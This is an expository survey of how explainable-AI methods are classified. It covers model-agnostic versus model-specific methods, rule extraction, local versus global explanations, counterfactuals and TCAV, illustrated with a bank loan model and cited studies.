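The post-hoc methods a person can run on a bank's neural network depend on what the bank gives them. The bank might let them submit made-up applications and read the scores, or it might give them a copy of the network, perhaps with the records of past loans.

Most surveys classify methods as "model-agnostic" or "model-specific", but they define these terms in two ways. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) calls a method model-agnostic if it can interpret any type of black-box model and model-specific if it can interpret only one type. Schwalbe and Finzel call a method model-agnostic if it needs only the model's inputs and outputs, and model-specific if it needs access to the model's internal processing or architecture. LIME is model-agnostic under both definitions. But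 the first definition is about the range of models a method can interpret, while the second is about the access it needs, and researchers had separate words for these in 1995.

### The vocabulary of rule extraction

In the late 1980s, researchers began to extract rules from trained neural networks. Such a method might produce the rule "if the debt ratio is above 40% and there is more than one late payment, refuse" from the bank's network. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, proposed a scheme for classifying these methods that later authors still use. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks*, list the scheme's five dimensions: the form of the rules, their quality, the complexity of the algorithm, translucency and portability. Translucency is how much a method uses the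 network's internals, and portability is how well it works with other architectures and ways of training.

Translucency has three categories:

- A **pedagogical** method treats the network as a black box. It runs the network on many inputs, records the outputs and learns rules from the pairs.
- A **decompositional** method finds a rule for each hidden and output unit, then combines the rules. One unit in the bank's network might become active only when debts are high and payments late.
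- An **eclectic** method uses some knowledge of the internals to help a program that learns rules.

*Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) says that a 1998 paper added a "compositional" category for methods that turn recurrent networks into state machines. Later surveys mostly leave the category out.

The boundary between eclectic and decompositional methods has never been clear. DeepRED (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, 2016), a method designed for networks with several hidden layers, is an example. It runs the training examples through the network and records the activity of every hidden unit. It then fits a decision tree that predicts the output from the last hidden layer. For each test in that tree, such as "unit 2 is above 0.5", it fits a new tree that predicts the result from the layer before, and so on back to the inputs. Finally, it merges the rules and deletes any that contradict themselves.

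Zilke and colleagues call DeepRED decompositional, but Schwalbe and Finzel call it eclectic because it uses the network's intermediate outputs without needing the full architecture. Both labels are defensible because DeepRED builds its rules layer by layer, as a decompositional method does, but learns them from recorded activity without using the network's weights.

Schwalbe and Finzel match three terms from Yao's *Knowledge extracted from trained neural networks* (2005) with newer ones. Pedagogical methods are also called black-box or model-agnostic, decompositional methods white-box or model-specific, and eclectic methods grey-box or hybrid. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) likewise equates pedagogical with model-agnostic and decompositional with model-specific.

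Some papers use these terms differently. Bodria and colleagues use "black-box explanation" for every post-hoc method, including those that rely on a model's internals. According to El Mekkaoui and colleagues, one early survey called pedagogical methods "global", meaning that they dealt with the whole network, and the others "local", meaning that they dealt with single units. "Local" now nearly always refers to explaining one output.

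### Range and access

This dimension has at least five names. Schwalbe and Finzel treat portability, translucency and transferability as synonyms for how far a method depends on access to the model's internals. Ras, van Gerven and Haselager (2018), in *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning*, use "generalizability" for the range of architectures a method can explain. Sokol and Flach (2019), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, list the "applicable model class", which can be any model, one family of models, or one particular kind of model. They separately list "data and model transparency", which covers whether the model and data may be opaque.

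These terms are easily confused. El Mekkaoui and colleagues compare translucency to the modern distinction between model-agnostic and model-specific methods. They compare portability to the distinction between intrinsic and post-hoc methods in one passage, but call it a special case of the agnostic/specific distinction in another.

*Properties of Explanations*, a chapter of an online textbook, has a separate term for each of the two ideas. Translucency is how much a method relies on looking into the model, and portability is the range of models it works with. Low translucency leads to high portability, since a method that ignores the internals isn't affected when they change. This explains why one pair of words has usually been enough for both ideas, but five methods show that the ideas are different.

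*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes KernelSHAP, which estimates SHAP scores by running the model on many inputs where some features keep the applicant's values and the rest take values from other people. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) describes TreeSHAP, which calculates the scores from the branches and leaves of a tree-based model. Gradient methods, such as integrated gradients, use how fast the output changes as each input changes. Grad-CAM explains convolutional image classifiers, which apply the same small filters across a whole picture. It combines the activity of one layer of filters with gradients to make a heatmap of the regions that mattered.

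| Access needed | Works on any model | Works only on some models |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | KernelSHAP | (empty) |
| Gradients or internal activity | (empty) | Gradient methods (differentiable models); Grad-CAM (convolutional networks); DeepRED (feedforward networks) |
| Full structure and parameters | (empty) | TreeSHAP (tree-based models) |

The two empty cells on the left will stay empty because no internal part is common to all models. A decision tree, for example, has no hidden layers, and its gradient is zero almost everywhere because its output changes only in jumps.

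A method could belong in the empty cell at the top right, although none of these five does. Suppose an outsider knows the bank uses logistic regression on four features but doesn't know the weights. The outsider submits one application, then four more that each change a different feature of the first. The outsider can then convert the five scores back into values of s, the weighted sum behind each score, and solve for all four weights and the constant. This method requires only inputs and outputs, but it works only on logistic regression.

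SHAP appears in two cells because it is a family of methods. Lundberg and Lee describe two model-agnostic ways of estimating the scores and four that work only on particular types of model. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's score is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. If the average debt ratio were 30%, our applicant's 45% would contribute −0.05 × 15 = −0.75 to s. This calculation requires no queries to the model. Many surveys call SHAP model-agnostic, but that is true of only some versions.

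Even careful surveys mislabel methods when they don't separate the range of models a method works on from the access it needs. In their overview of methods for tabular data, Bodria and colleagues mark layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) as model-agnostic and TREPAN as model-specific. LRP passes relevance scores backwards through a network's layers, so it needs access to the network's internals. TREPAN is a pedagogical method that builds a decision tree by querying a network. Its inventors presented it as a tool for neural networks, which may explain the label, but the procedure doesn't require one.

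### Do the categories shift as models change?

Søgaard objects that the leading models keep changing, and so does what counts as model-specific. He asks how to classify a method that applies to all known models but not to all possible ones.

A method can come to cover fewer of the models in use even if the method itself doesn't change, which is a good objection to classifying methods by range. In 2019, Lundberg and colleagues described tree-based models as the most popular non-linear models, and TreeSHAP covered many of the models a bank was likely to use. Neural networks now lead the benchmarks for tabular data, so TreeSHAP covers fewer of the best models. A range can also grow. An earlier method, CAM, worked only on networks with a certain design, but *Grad-CAM* (2016) generalises it to any architecture based on a convolutional network, with no redesign or retraining.

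The objection is much weaker against classifying methods by access. It is still true that TreeSHAP needs the structure of the trees and KernelSHAP needs only inputs and outputs. New architectures do raise some questions about access, since someone who wants to use Grad-CAM on a network without convolutional layers must decide which part is equivalent. But the access a method needs doesn't depend on which models are popular. It is better for a reference classification to record the required access and list the compatible models separately, with a date.

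### Why model-agnostic methods are nearly always post-hoc

An ante-hoc explanation doesn't carry over to a model that works differently. For example, the weights of a logistic regression explain only that regression. Schwalbe and Finzel therefore class all transparent and self-explaining models as model-specific. Søgaard reaches the same conclusion because a built-in explanation must be trained jointly with the model, which requires it to be compatible with the model's architecture.

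Some methods only appear to be exceptions, such as MAPLE, which Bodria and colleagues label both intrinsic and post-hoc, as well as model-agnostic. MAPLE fits linear models to small neighbourhoods of the data, and a user can either rely on their predictions directly or use them to imitate another model. Once the user specifies which they are doing, MAPLE fits the classification, either as a particular kind of model that explains itself or as an ordinary post-hoc method.

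Every model-agnostic method is post-hoc, which Søgaard considers a redundancy in existing taxonomies. But some post-hoc methods, such as TreeSHAP, Grad-CAM and DeepRED, work on only some models, so you can't tell what access a method requires just from knowing that it is post-hoc.

### Data, scores and queries

Some methods need data as well as access to the model. KernelSHAP uses only the model's inputs and outputs, but it also needs data on other applicants, because most models can't process an application with blank entries. Lundberg and Lee fill the blanks with values from the training set and average the results. An auditor who can query the bank's model but has no sample of applicants would have to make one up, and the scores would depend on the made-up data. DeepRED needs training examples as well as the model's internal activity, and influence functions need the training set itself.

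Methods also differ in the type of output they need. Schwalbe and Finzel point out that methods for explaining classifiers often require a continuous score rather than the final category. If our applicant's debt ratio fell from 45% to 40%, the score would rise from 0.71 to 0.76, but the decision would still be "refused". Someone who can see the scores therefore learns that debt matters and roughly how much, which the decision alone would not reveal. Surrogates built with inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules from positive and negative examples, instead need a yes-or-no output.

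The number of queries is often the tightest limit. Calculating Shapley values exactly, rather than estimating them as SHAP does, requires considering every subset of the features. These values come from game theory. The bank's four features have only 2⁴ = 16 subsets, but 20 features have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. If each subset requires an average over 100 other applicants, one explanation takes about 105 million queries, or about 29 hours at 1,000 queries a second.

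KernelSHAP avoids this by sampling. With 2,000 subsets it would need 200,000 queries and take a little over three minutes, but the scores would be estimates that vary from run to run. That is acceptable for one applicant but slow for a whole database. For a dataset of 3,939 kidney patients and 333 features, Lundberg and colleagues calculated that precise model-agnostic estimates would have taken almost two days of processor time, or more than three years if they included interactions between features. TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to compute exact values in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

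Queries can partly replace access to internals. Someone who can only query the model can approximate a gradient by raising each feature slightly and noting how the output changes. For integrated gradients with 50 steps and 20 features, this takes 50 × 21 = 1,050 queries, because each step needs one query per feature and one for the unchanged input. A colour image with 150,000 input values needs about 7.5 million queries. Someone with access to the network can calculate all the gradients for a step in a single backward pass.

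Some problems are hard to solve with queries alone. Zilke and colleagues built a network by hand to compute the parity of eight binary inputs, meaning whether an odd number of them are 1. A standard rule learner needs all 256 input combinations to learn parity, because changing any single input reverses the answer. Given 150 examples and the activity of the hidden layers, DeepRED successfully extracted the rules and outperformed a pedagogical method. The hand-built network suited DeepRED because its hidden layers broke the problem into small steps. A trained network may not divide the problem so clearly, and Schwalbe and Finzel note that DeepRED produces rules of a reasonable length only for small networks.

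### What each level of access allows

A customer usually has only one input and one decision, which is not enough to run any of the methods in the table, so they have to rely on whatever explanation the bank provides. If the bank offered an online form that returned a decision for any set of figures, the customer could at least check a counterfactual. With a copy of the parameters, a customer could in principle do everything an auditor can, though few customers would know how.

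An outside auditor with query access can run KernelSHAP, search for counterfactuals, and submit pairs of applications that differ only in a sensitive feature. The bank may limit the number of queries for a legitimate reason: five were enough to copy the logistic regression above. Sokol and Flach want the documentation of every explanation method to cover how much the method leaks about the model and its training data. With only query access, the auditor also cannot confirm that the model answering the queries is the one that makes the decisions. With a copy of the model, the auditor can use gradients or TreeSHAP and run as many queries as the hardware allows. To trace a refusal to particular past loans, the auditor also needs the training data.

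Developers who train their own model have all of this, and can also arrange for better explanations in advance by choosing a tree-based model so that TreeSHAP will work, or by saving the checkpoints that TracIn needs. But Ras and colleagues note that many developers build applications around networks made by others. If a bank rents its model from a supplier that returns only scores, the bank's developers can do no more than an auditor with query access.

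## Explaining one output, a group of outputs or the whole model

Methods that need the same access to the bank's model can differ in how much of its behaviour they explain. A local explanation covers one output, or the model's behaviour close to one input. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all its inputs. A cohort explanation covers a group of inputs, such as all applicants with young accounts. Some authors call them semi-local, and *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) calls them regional.

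The terms "model explanation" and "outcome explanation" are common but only roughly equivalent to "global" and "local" explanation. Bodria and colleagues match the first with global methods and the second with local ones. But *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti and colleagues, 2018) defines both as using a surrogate model, which imitates the black box either everywhere or for one case. A plot of how the average score changes with the debt ratio describes the whole model without imitating it, so Guidotti and colleagues put such plots in a third category, "black box inspection". Søgaard points out that integrated gradients, a local method, doesn't fit the definition of outcome explanation either, because it explains one outcome without a surrogate.

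"Scope" is even easier to misread. Most authors who use the word mean the choice between local and global, but Schwalbe and Finzel give it as another name for the object of an explanation, which might be the model's processing, internal representations, training, uncertainty or data. In that sense, a method that explains training and a method that explains processing differ in scope even if both are global.

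### Three ways to draw the line

Schwalbe and Finzel sort explanations by where they are valid, whereas the definitions above sort them by what they describe. They call an explanation local if it holds in the neighbourhood of one input or a group of inputs, and global if it holds over the complete input space, so cohort explanations count as local.

Søgaard classifies methods as global or local by their procedure, not by the content of the explanation. A method is global if and only if it includes an inductive step, in which it fits new parameters by minimising some error over a sample of data. A global method typically needs a representative sample, whereas a local method can work on a single input.

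Here is how the three definitions classify four methods. A contrastive pair is two inputs shown side by side, such as two nearly identical applications, only one of which the bank approved.

| Method | What the explanation describes | Where it is valid | Whether the method fits parameters on a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | local | local | local, according to Søgaard |
| TCAV | usually cohort | unclear | global |
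| Influence functions | local | local | local |
| Contrastive pairs | a cohort of two | local | local |

The definitions classify TCAV differently because it has two stages. It learns a direction for a concept from examples, then checks how that direction affects the model's output for particular applicants. The direction is meant to apply to every input, each check covers one applicant, and the reported frequency covers the group the analyst tested. Søgaard calls TCAV global because the direction comes from a sample and would be wrong if the sample were unrepresentative. That warning is useful, but a result for refused applicants provides no information about approved ones.

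All three definitions make influence functions local. Søgaard classifies TracIn as global, even though, like influence functions, it scores past loans by their effect on one new case. This is hard to justify, because TracIn's formula fits no new parameters and Søgaard argues elsewhere in the same paper that every method that explains by means of training examples, as TracIn does, must be local.

### How LIME can fit a surrogate and still be local

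LIME is global under a literal reading of Søgaard's definition. Fitting its weighted sum is an inductive step, and Søgaard includes linear approximation among his examples of inductive functions.

Søgaard nevertheless insists that LIME is local. The best defence of this is that LIME makes its altered copies from a single application, so it doesn't need a sample that represents the bank's customers. LIME is local if we amend the definition so that a method counts as global only when it is fitted on a representative sample.

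The amendment conflicts with Søgaard's theorem that only global methods can be unfaithful. Søgaard derives the theorem from the original definition, on the grounds that local methods read quantities off the model and don't try to simulate anything. This is plausible for a gradient but false for LIME, which simulates the model near one input and can do it badly. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, warn that no faithful linear explanation may exist if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that the fitting itself introduces uncertainty. Søgaard therefore cannot both classify LIME as a local method and keep the theorem.

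KernelSHAP is harder to classify. It also obtains its scores by solving a fitting problem, and it fills in missing features with values from other applicants, who ought to represent the population. Even the amended definition seems to make it global, although it explains one applicant's score. Nearly everyone calls partial dependence plots global, but they take averages and fit nothing (unless an average counts as a fitted parameter), so for Søgaard they would be a local method applied many times.

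Søgaard accepts such results because any local method can produce statistics about a whole dataset, so a taxonomy based on how methods are used will classify everything as both local and global. He adds that global methods can't be applied locally, but this is too strong. If an auditor fits a decision tree to imitate the bank's network, our applicant's path through the tree is a local explanation, and Guidotti and colleagues give such paths as an example of one. The path may be a poor explanation if the tree is wrong about this applicant.

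What an explanation describes matters most when choosing a method, because it determines which question the explanation answers. It is useful to record separately whether the method learns from a sample, so that users know what data to supply and one way the result could be wrong.

### A flat line that hides two slopes

Local and global explanations of the same model can seem to contradict each other. Take a model with two features,

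f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ · x₂,

where x₂ is +1 for half of the people in the data and −1 for the other half. Does x₁ matter?

A partial dependence plot answers this by averaging. To find its height at x₁ = 2, an analyst sets x₁ to 2 for everybody in the data, leaves their other features alone, runs the model on each altered record and averages the outputs. Half of the outputs are 2 and half are −2, so the average is 0. In general, the height of the curve is

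(1/n) Σ f(x₁, x₂⁽ⁱ⁾) = x₁ · (½ · 1 + ½ · (−1)) = 0,

where x₂⁽ⁱ⁾ is the value of x₂ for person i. The plot is a flat line at zero. Anyone who saw only this plot would conclude that x₁ has no effect, when in fact changing x₁ changes the output for every single person.

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot uses the same altered records without averaging the outputs. It draws one curve per person, showing how that person's output would change with x₁. Here each person's curve is a line whose slope equals their x₂, either +1 or −1, so the plot looks like a large X. The partial dependence curve is the average of these lines.

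A single ICE curve is also misleading. Somebody with x₂ = +1 would see a rising line and might tell a friend to raise x₁, which would lower the friend's output if the friend had x₂ = −1. The full set of curves shows that raising x₁ increases the output for some people and lowers it for others, but not that the direction depends on x₂. An analyst has to discover that separately, for example by colouring the curves according to x₂.

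All this happens because of an interaction, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. Without interactions, the ICE curves are parallel and have the same shape as their average. In the bank's logistic regression, whether there is an interaction depends on the scale. If we plot s, the weighted sum, every applicant's curve for the debt ratio falls by 0.05 per percentage point. If we plot the probability of repayment, the curves are no longer parallel. Cutting the debt ratio by ten points raises our applicant's score by 0.09, but raises the score of someone whose score starts at 0.95 by only 0.02.

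### Interactions in fitted models

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues introduced ICE plots in *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013), using a simulation much like the one above. They trained a tree-based model on 1,000 simulated records in which one feature had a slope of −5 or +5, depending on the sign of another feature. The partial dependence plot was nearly flat, while the ICE curves clearly rose or fell.

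They found the same pattern in data from a clinical trial. Their model predicted the severity of depression in 156 patients who had received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. The choice of treatment made no difference to the prediction on average, but for individual patients it changed the prediction by up to three points in either direction on a standard scale of symptoms, a difference that Goldstein and colleagues consider highly significant clinically. The model generally predicted that married patients would do better with therapy and unmarried patients with the drug.

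ICE curves describe the model, so this doesn't establish that marriage changes how people respond to treatment. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that differences between the curves can come from noise or overfitting. To test for this, Goldstein and colleagues created artificial data in which the treatment had the same effect on everyone, trained new models on it, and hid the real plot among 19 plots from those models. A viewer who guessed would have a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real one. The depression plot was easy to identify. A plot of how acidity affected predicted wine quality was much less distinctive, although its curves also differed.

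Both kinds of plot also have the weakness of relying on model outputs for people who may not exist. *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the example of a model that predicts walking speed from height and weight. To find the average at a height of two metres, the procedure assigns that height to everyone, including people who weigh less than 50 kg. The training data probably contained no one like that, so the average includes guesses. Goldstein and colleagues suggest marking each person's real value on their ICE curve to show where the data end. Accumulated local effects plots reduce the problem by measuring small changes only among people whose real values are close to the point being examined, then adding up the changes.

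### Splitting the average into cohorts

In the two-feature example, one plot for people with x₂ = +1 and another for people with x₂ = −1 would describe the model perfectly. GADGET, a method by Herbinger and colleagues, finds such groups automatically. It builds a decision tree, choosing the splits that most reduce the differences between the individual curves, then draws an average curve for each resulting region. Because simple rules define the regions, the user learns both that an effect varies and when it is positive.

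Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues (2024), in *Effector*, measured how much this can add for a neural network that predicts hourly bicycle rentals. Adding together one global curve per feature reproduced 70.3% of the variation in the network's predictions. After their software split some of the curves by region, the sum reproduced 90.2%. Most of the gain came from splitting the hour-of-day curve, because the network predicts two commuting peaks on working days and a single leisure peak on other days. In the two-feature example, with x₁ averaging zero, the global curves would reproduce none of the variation and the regional curves all of it.

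Each split of a curve into regional curves adds another plot to read, so Gkolemis and colleagues keep a split only if it makes the whole explanation noticeably more accurate. For instance, they rejected a split of the curve for the year because the split by hour had already captured the same interaction.

### Building global explanations from local ones

Ribeiro and colleagues propose an alternative to partial dependence for combining local results, called submodular pick, for people who must decide whether to trust a model as a whole. It selects a small set of inputs whose LIME explanations are representative and don't repeat one another. "Submodular" refers to diminishing returns, meaning that an explanation adds less to the set if it overlaps heavily with those already chosen.

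Picking examples avoids averaging, so each explanation is still true or false of a particular case. However, the selection can miss some of the model's behavior. If the procedure treats two explanations as redundant whenever they name the same features, then in the two-feature example it might show one person for whom x₁ raises the output but nobody for whom x₁ lowers it.

The most common summary of SHAP scores is their average size, ignoring sign. If x₁ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, independently of x₂, SHAP splits each output equally, so both features get a score of x₁x₂/2. The plain average of these scores is zero, which, like the flat line, wrongly suggests that the features don't matter. The average size is 0.25 for each feature, which correctly shows that both matter. But a bar chart of these averages doesn't show the direction of either effect, or that neither feature has any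 effect without the other.

Lundberg and colleagues point out that averaging sizes also mixes up how strong an effect is with how common it is. If a record of bankruptcy changes the score of 1% of the bank's applicants by 0.50 and has no effect on the rest, while the postal code changes everyone's score by 0.005, both features have an average of 0.005. But only the bankruptcy record is likely to decide whether somebody gets a loan. Lundberg and colleagues prefer to plot a dot for every person, so a rare, strong effect appears as a few dots far from the centre. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) plots each person's score for a feature against the value of that feature. For x₁, this plot would again show the X that the average hid.

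SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis) groups local explanations instead of averaging them. As Schwalbe and Finzel describe it, the method produces a heatmap for each of many images, showing which parts mattered, then clusters similar heatmaps. The aim is to expose distinct patterns of behaviour, including spurious ones. A version for the bank might show that most refusals depend on debt, while a small cluster depends on a field that one branch always leaves blank. An average over all refusals would barely show the second group. Clustering doesn't identify which patterns are bad reasons for a refusal, so a person still has to inspect each cluster.

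None of these summaries can replace the model. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) makes this point about LIME, whose separate local explanations don't combine into an imitation of the whole black box. It also criticizes rules fitted directly to the whole model, which tend to be either inaccurate or too complex to read. It proposes starting with local rules, written in a more expressive language, and working towards an explanation of the overall logic.

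### Do individuals need local explanations and regulators global ones?

Many authors say that local explanations suit the people affected by a decision, and that global explanations suit whoever oversees the model. Søgaard describes local methods as a way to explain why a customer was assessed as high-risk, and global methods as a way to characterise bias and test robustness. Gkolemis and colleagues list auditing among the tasks that require a global explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested a similar match, but only as a hypothesis.

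Local explanations are clearly useful to individuals. A person with x₂ = −1 who wants a higher output can get one by lowering x₁, but the flat global plot suggests that changing x₁ would have no effect.

The case for giving regulators global explanations is weaker, because the harm a regulator is looking for may be confined to a subgroup. Herbinger and colleagues trained a model on data about 3,373 American defendants to predict whether COMPAS, the proprietary system discussed earlier, would rate them as high risk for violent reoffending. On average, the predicted risk was only slightly higher for African-American defendants than for white defendants, and only slightly higher for women than for men. They then used GADGET to split the defendants by age and number of prior crimes. The differences by ethnicity and gender were especially large among people over 32 with many prior crimes and people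 under 32 with few. A regulator who saw only the averages could have dismissed a disparity that was substantial for some defendants. Herbinger and colleagues caution that they examined their own model, so the result doesn't show how COMPAS itself works. *REPID* (2022), which describes an earlier method for finding such subgroups, says that explanations made by averaging are often not valid for many individuals.

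Local explanations can also reveal faults in the whole model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it was right 94% of the time on held-out data. LIME's explanation of one prediction showed that the classifier relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. In a separate experiment, people without expertise used LIME's explanations of single outputs to judge which of two classifiers would work better in the real world, and they chose correctly. Regulators have to make the same kind of judgement about whole models.

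Individuals also sometimes need more than a local explanation. If our applicant learns that their debt ratio lowered their score by 0.10, they know what to work on, but not whether the bank's model penalises debt more heavily for people like them. To find out, they would need to compare their explanation with those of other applicants with similar debts, and only the bank or an auditor is likely to have those explanations.

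## What an explanation contains and how it is computed

Two local explanations of the same refusal can take very different forms. SHAP would give our applicant four scores, while a counterfactual would give them an altered version of their application that the bank would have approved.

Many taxonomies have a dimension for this difference, but it often mixes things that vary independently. Søgaard points to a scheme that lists "hidden semantics" beside "examples" and "rules". Hidden semantics is a part of the model that someone might want explained, whereas examples and rules are forms that an explanation might take. Schwalbe and Finzel avoid this by separating the object of an explanation, its type of output and its presentation. The way a method computes its answer is a fourth matter. Take the sentence "Your debt ratio lowered your score by 0.10":

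- The **object** is what someone wants explained, here one output of the model.
- The **content** is the kind of information in the answer, here a score for an input feature.
- The **computation** is the procedure behind it. SHAP runs the model many times with some features removed.
- The **presentation** is the form in which the applicant receives it, here an English sentence.

An analyst could compute such a score from gradients instead, or draw it as a bar in a chart, without changing the object or the content.

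### What there is to explain

Most methods explain how a model gets from inputs to outputs, but some explain something else. Network Dissection explains the inside of an image classifier by matching each filter with a concept, such as a colour, a material or a part of an object. It chooses the concept whose labelled regions best overlap the places where the filter is active. Influence functions explain the effect of the training data on a model. The t-SNE method draws high-dimensional data as a two-dimensional map without involving a model, and Søgaard suggests that such techniques may not be methods for interpreting models.

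Even someone who wants to explain the model's processing has to choose which number to explain. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) distinguish several options, including the model's output for a particular person, its error on that person, and its average error over a whole dataset. If late payments lowered someone's score but the person went on to repay, an explanation of the score would give late payments a negative number, while an explanation of the error would show that they made the prediction worse. Explaining the average error shows how much the model's accuracy depends on each feature, but not why any particular person was refused.

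### Six kinds of content

| Content | Question it answers | Other names | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | How much did each input feature contribute to this output? | feature importance, feature relevance; for images, saliency map | integrated gradients |
| Surrogate model | Which simple model behaves like this one? | proxy model, explanation by simplification | Distill-and-Compare |
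| Rules | Under what conditions does the model give this output? | decision rules, logic rules | TREPAN |
| Examples and prototypes | Which cases resemble this one, shaped it or typify its class? | example-based explanation | influence functions |
| Counterfactual | What change to the input would have changed the output? | contrastive explanation (often broader) | Feature Tweaking |
| Concepts | How much does an idea that people have named affect the output? | concept attribution | TCAV |

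Some **feature attribution** methods are very coarse and only select a set of influential features without scoring them. Covert and colleagues regard this as an attribution in which every feature gets a one or a zero. "Feature importance" is the synonym for feature attribution most likely to cause confusion, because many people also use it for an average over a whole dataset.

**Surrogate models** go by many names, partly because some names refer to the model and others to the process of fitting it. "Model distillation", "model induction" and "student–teacher approach" describe the process. *Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats* (Vilone and Longo, 2021) describes one such method, Distill-and-Compare, which trains a simple "student" on the outputs of a complex "teacher". The student is a generalised additive model, which gives each feature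 its own curve and adds the results. Some authors reserve "surrogate" for a model that imitates the whole black box, but Schwalbe and Finzel use it for any helper model because the boundary is hard to draw. In LIME, for example, the weighted sum is a surrogate near one input, and its weights are a feature attribution.

Bodria and colleagues define **rules** as premises that a record must satisfy for a consequence to follow. Each path through a decision tree is a rule. TREPAN's trees allow more compact "M-of-N" tests, such as "at least two of these three: debt ratio above 40%, more than one late payment, accounts younger than three years". A rule contains information that an attribution lacks. A score of −0.10 for the debt ratio doesn't show whether a ratio of 44% would have made a difference, but a rule with a threshold at 40% does.

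**Examples** explain a case by showing other cases. A past loan that closely resembles the applicant's can have had almost no influence on the model's parameters, so choosing examples by similarity and choosing them by influence can give different results. A prototype is typical of a class and need not be a real case. Feature Visualization, for instance, uses gradients to generate an image that strongly activates some part of a network. Schwalbe and Finzel also count TCAV's concept directions as prototypes, because the directions describe a typical pattern of internal activity, while Bodria and colleagues restrict the word to examples that characterise a class.

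### What makes a counterfactual a good one

The bank's threshold of 0.80 requires a weighted sum s of about 1.39 in the logistic regression used earlier. Our applicant has 0.9. Many changes would close the gap:

| Change to the application | New s | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio of 35% instead of 45% | 1.40 | 0.80 |
| No late payments instead of two | 1.70 | 0.85 |
| Accounts seven years old on average instead of two | 1.40 | 0.80 |
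| Nine accounts in good standing instead of five | 1.50 | 0.82 |
| Debt ratio of 40% and accounts 4.5 years old on average | 1.40 | 0.80 |

All five are true statements about the model. Schwalbe and Finzel collect the properties that researchers want besides truth. The changed input should be valid, meaning such a person could exist. It should be close to the original and differ from it in few features (sparsity). The person should be able to act on the change, and the change should respect known causal relations.

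The applicant can't act on the second row because the late payments have already happened, and the third row requires a five-year wait. The fifth row is less sparse than the others. The fourth ignores a causal relation, since opening new accounts lowers the average age of all accounts. If the applicant has only the five accounts, opening four more would cut the average age from 2 years to 1.1, and the score would be 0.804 instead of 0.818, which is still just enough for a loan.

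The desiderata rule out some counterfactuals but do not identify a single best one. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* that one can always produce arbitrarily many counterfactuals for a decision, and ask what makes one better than another. A bank that reports only one counterfactual has therefore chosen which of the applicant's options to mention.

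Contrastive explanations and adversarial examples are easy to confuse with counterfactuals. A contrastive explanation gives the reason the model produced one output and not another. Some authors treat counterfactuals as a special case of this, since an explanation can contrast two outputs without proposing a new input. An adversarial example has the form of a counterfactual, because it is a changed input with a different output. But people who search for adversarial examples usually want a change too small for anyone to notice, which would be useless as advice. Advice for someone who has received an unfavourable decision is called algorithmic recourse, and it depends heavily on whether the person can act on it.

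### How TCAV measures a concept

A person who suspects that the bank's network penalises seasonal workers could use TCAV as follows:

1. The person collects some applications from seasonal workers and some from other people.
2. A program runs both sets through the network and records the activity of one hidden layer, which gives a list of numbers a for each applicant.
3. The program trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activity. The direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the seasonal workers, is the concept activation vector v.
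4. For each applicant under study, the program calculates ∇h(a) · v, where ∇h(a) shows how the network's output responds to small changes in the layer's activity. A positive result means that a small step towards "seasonal work" would raise the output.
5. The program reports the share of applicants with a positive result.

Suppose the layer has two units, v is (0.6, 0.8), and for one applicant ∇h(a) is (0.5, −0.6). The dot product is 0.30 − 0.48 = −0.18, so the concept counts against this applicant. If it counts against 80 of 100 refused applicants, the score is 0.20. This score is a frequency, so a tiny effect on every applicant gives the same score as a large one.

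A linear classifier will find some direction even if the examples have nothing in common, so analysts repeat the procedure with random sets of examples for comparison. TCAV is also limited to concepts that someone thought to test. ACE avoids this limit by clustering patches of images according to the activity they cause in the network and treating each cluster as a candidate concept. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers use on language models, don't need labelled concepts either.

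### Forward and backward computation

Søgaard sorts computations by their direction through the network. A forward function runs the model, perhaps on an altered input, and records the activity of its layers. A backward function passes quantities such as gradients or relevance scores from the output towards the input. A method is backward if it contains any backward function, and forward otherwise. Combining this distinction with the one between local and global methods gives four classes.

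The direction of a computation doesn't determine what the explanation contains. Søgaard observes that local backward methods always produce feature attributions, which he presents as an empirical pattern, but the pattern depends on how he classifies the methods. He lists influence functions as local and forward, but they use gradients of the model's error, which makes them backward by his own definition. They are a counterexample to the pattern because they score training examples, such as past loans, instead of input features. He also calls concept activation methods forward, which fits the first three steps of TCAV but not the fourth, which uses a gradient. A program can also use gradients to search for a counterfactual.

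### Removing features

Covert and colleagues found that 26 existing methods, including SHAP and LIME, work by removing features and observing the effect on the model. Three choices define each method: how it removes features, which behaviour of the model it examines, and how it summarises the results. The choices are independent, so Covert and colleagues were able to build more than 60 new methods by recombining them.

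Each method needs a convention for removing a feature. A program can set the feature to zero or to a default value, such as grey for part of an image. It can fill in values from other people, or only from people whose other features match the applicant's. It can also train a separate model without the feature. Some conventions remove less than they seem to. Blurring an image, for instance, leaves large objects such as mountains visible.

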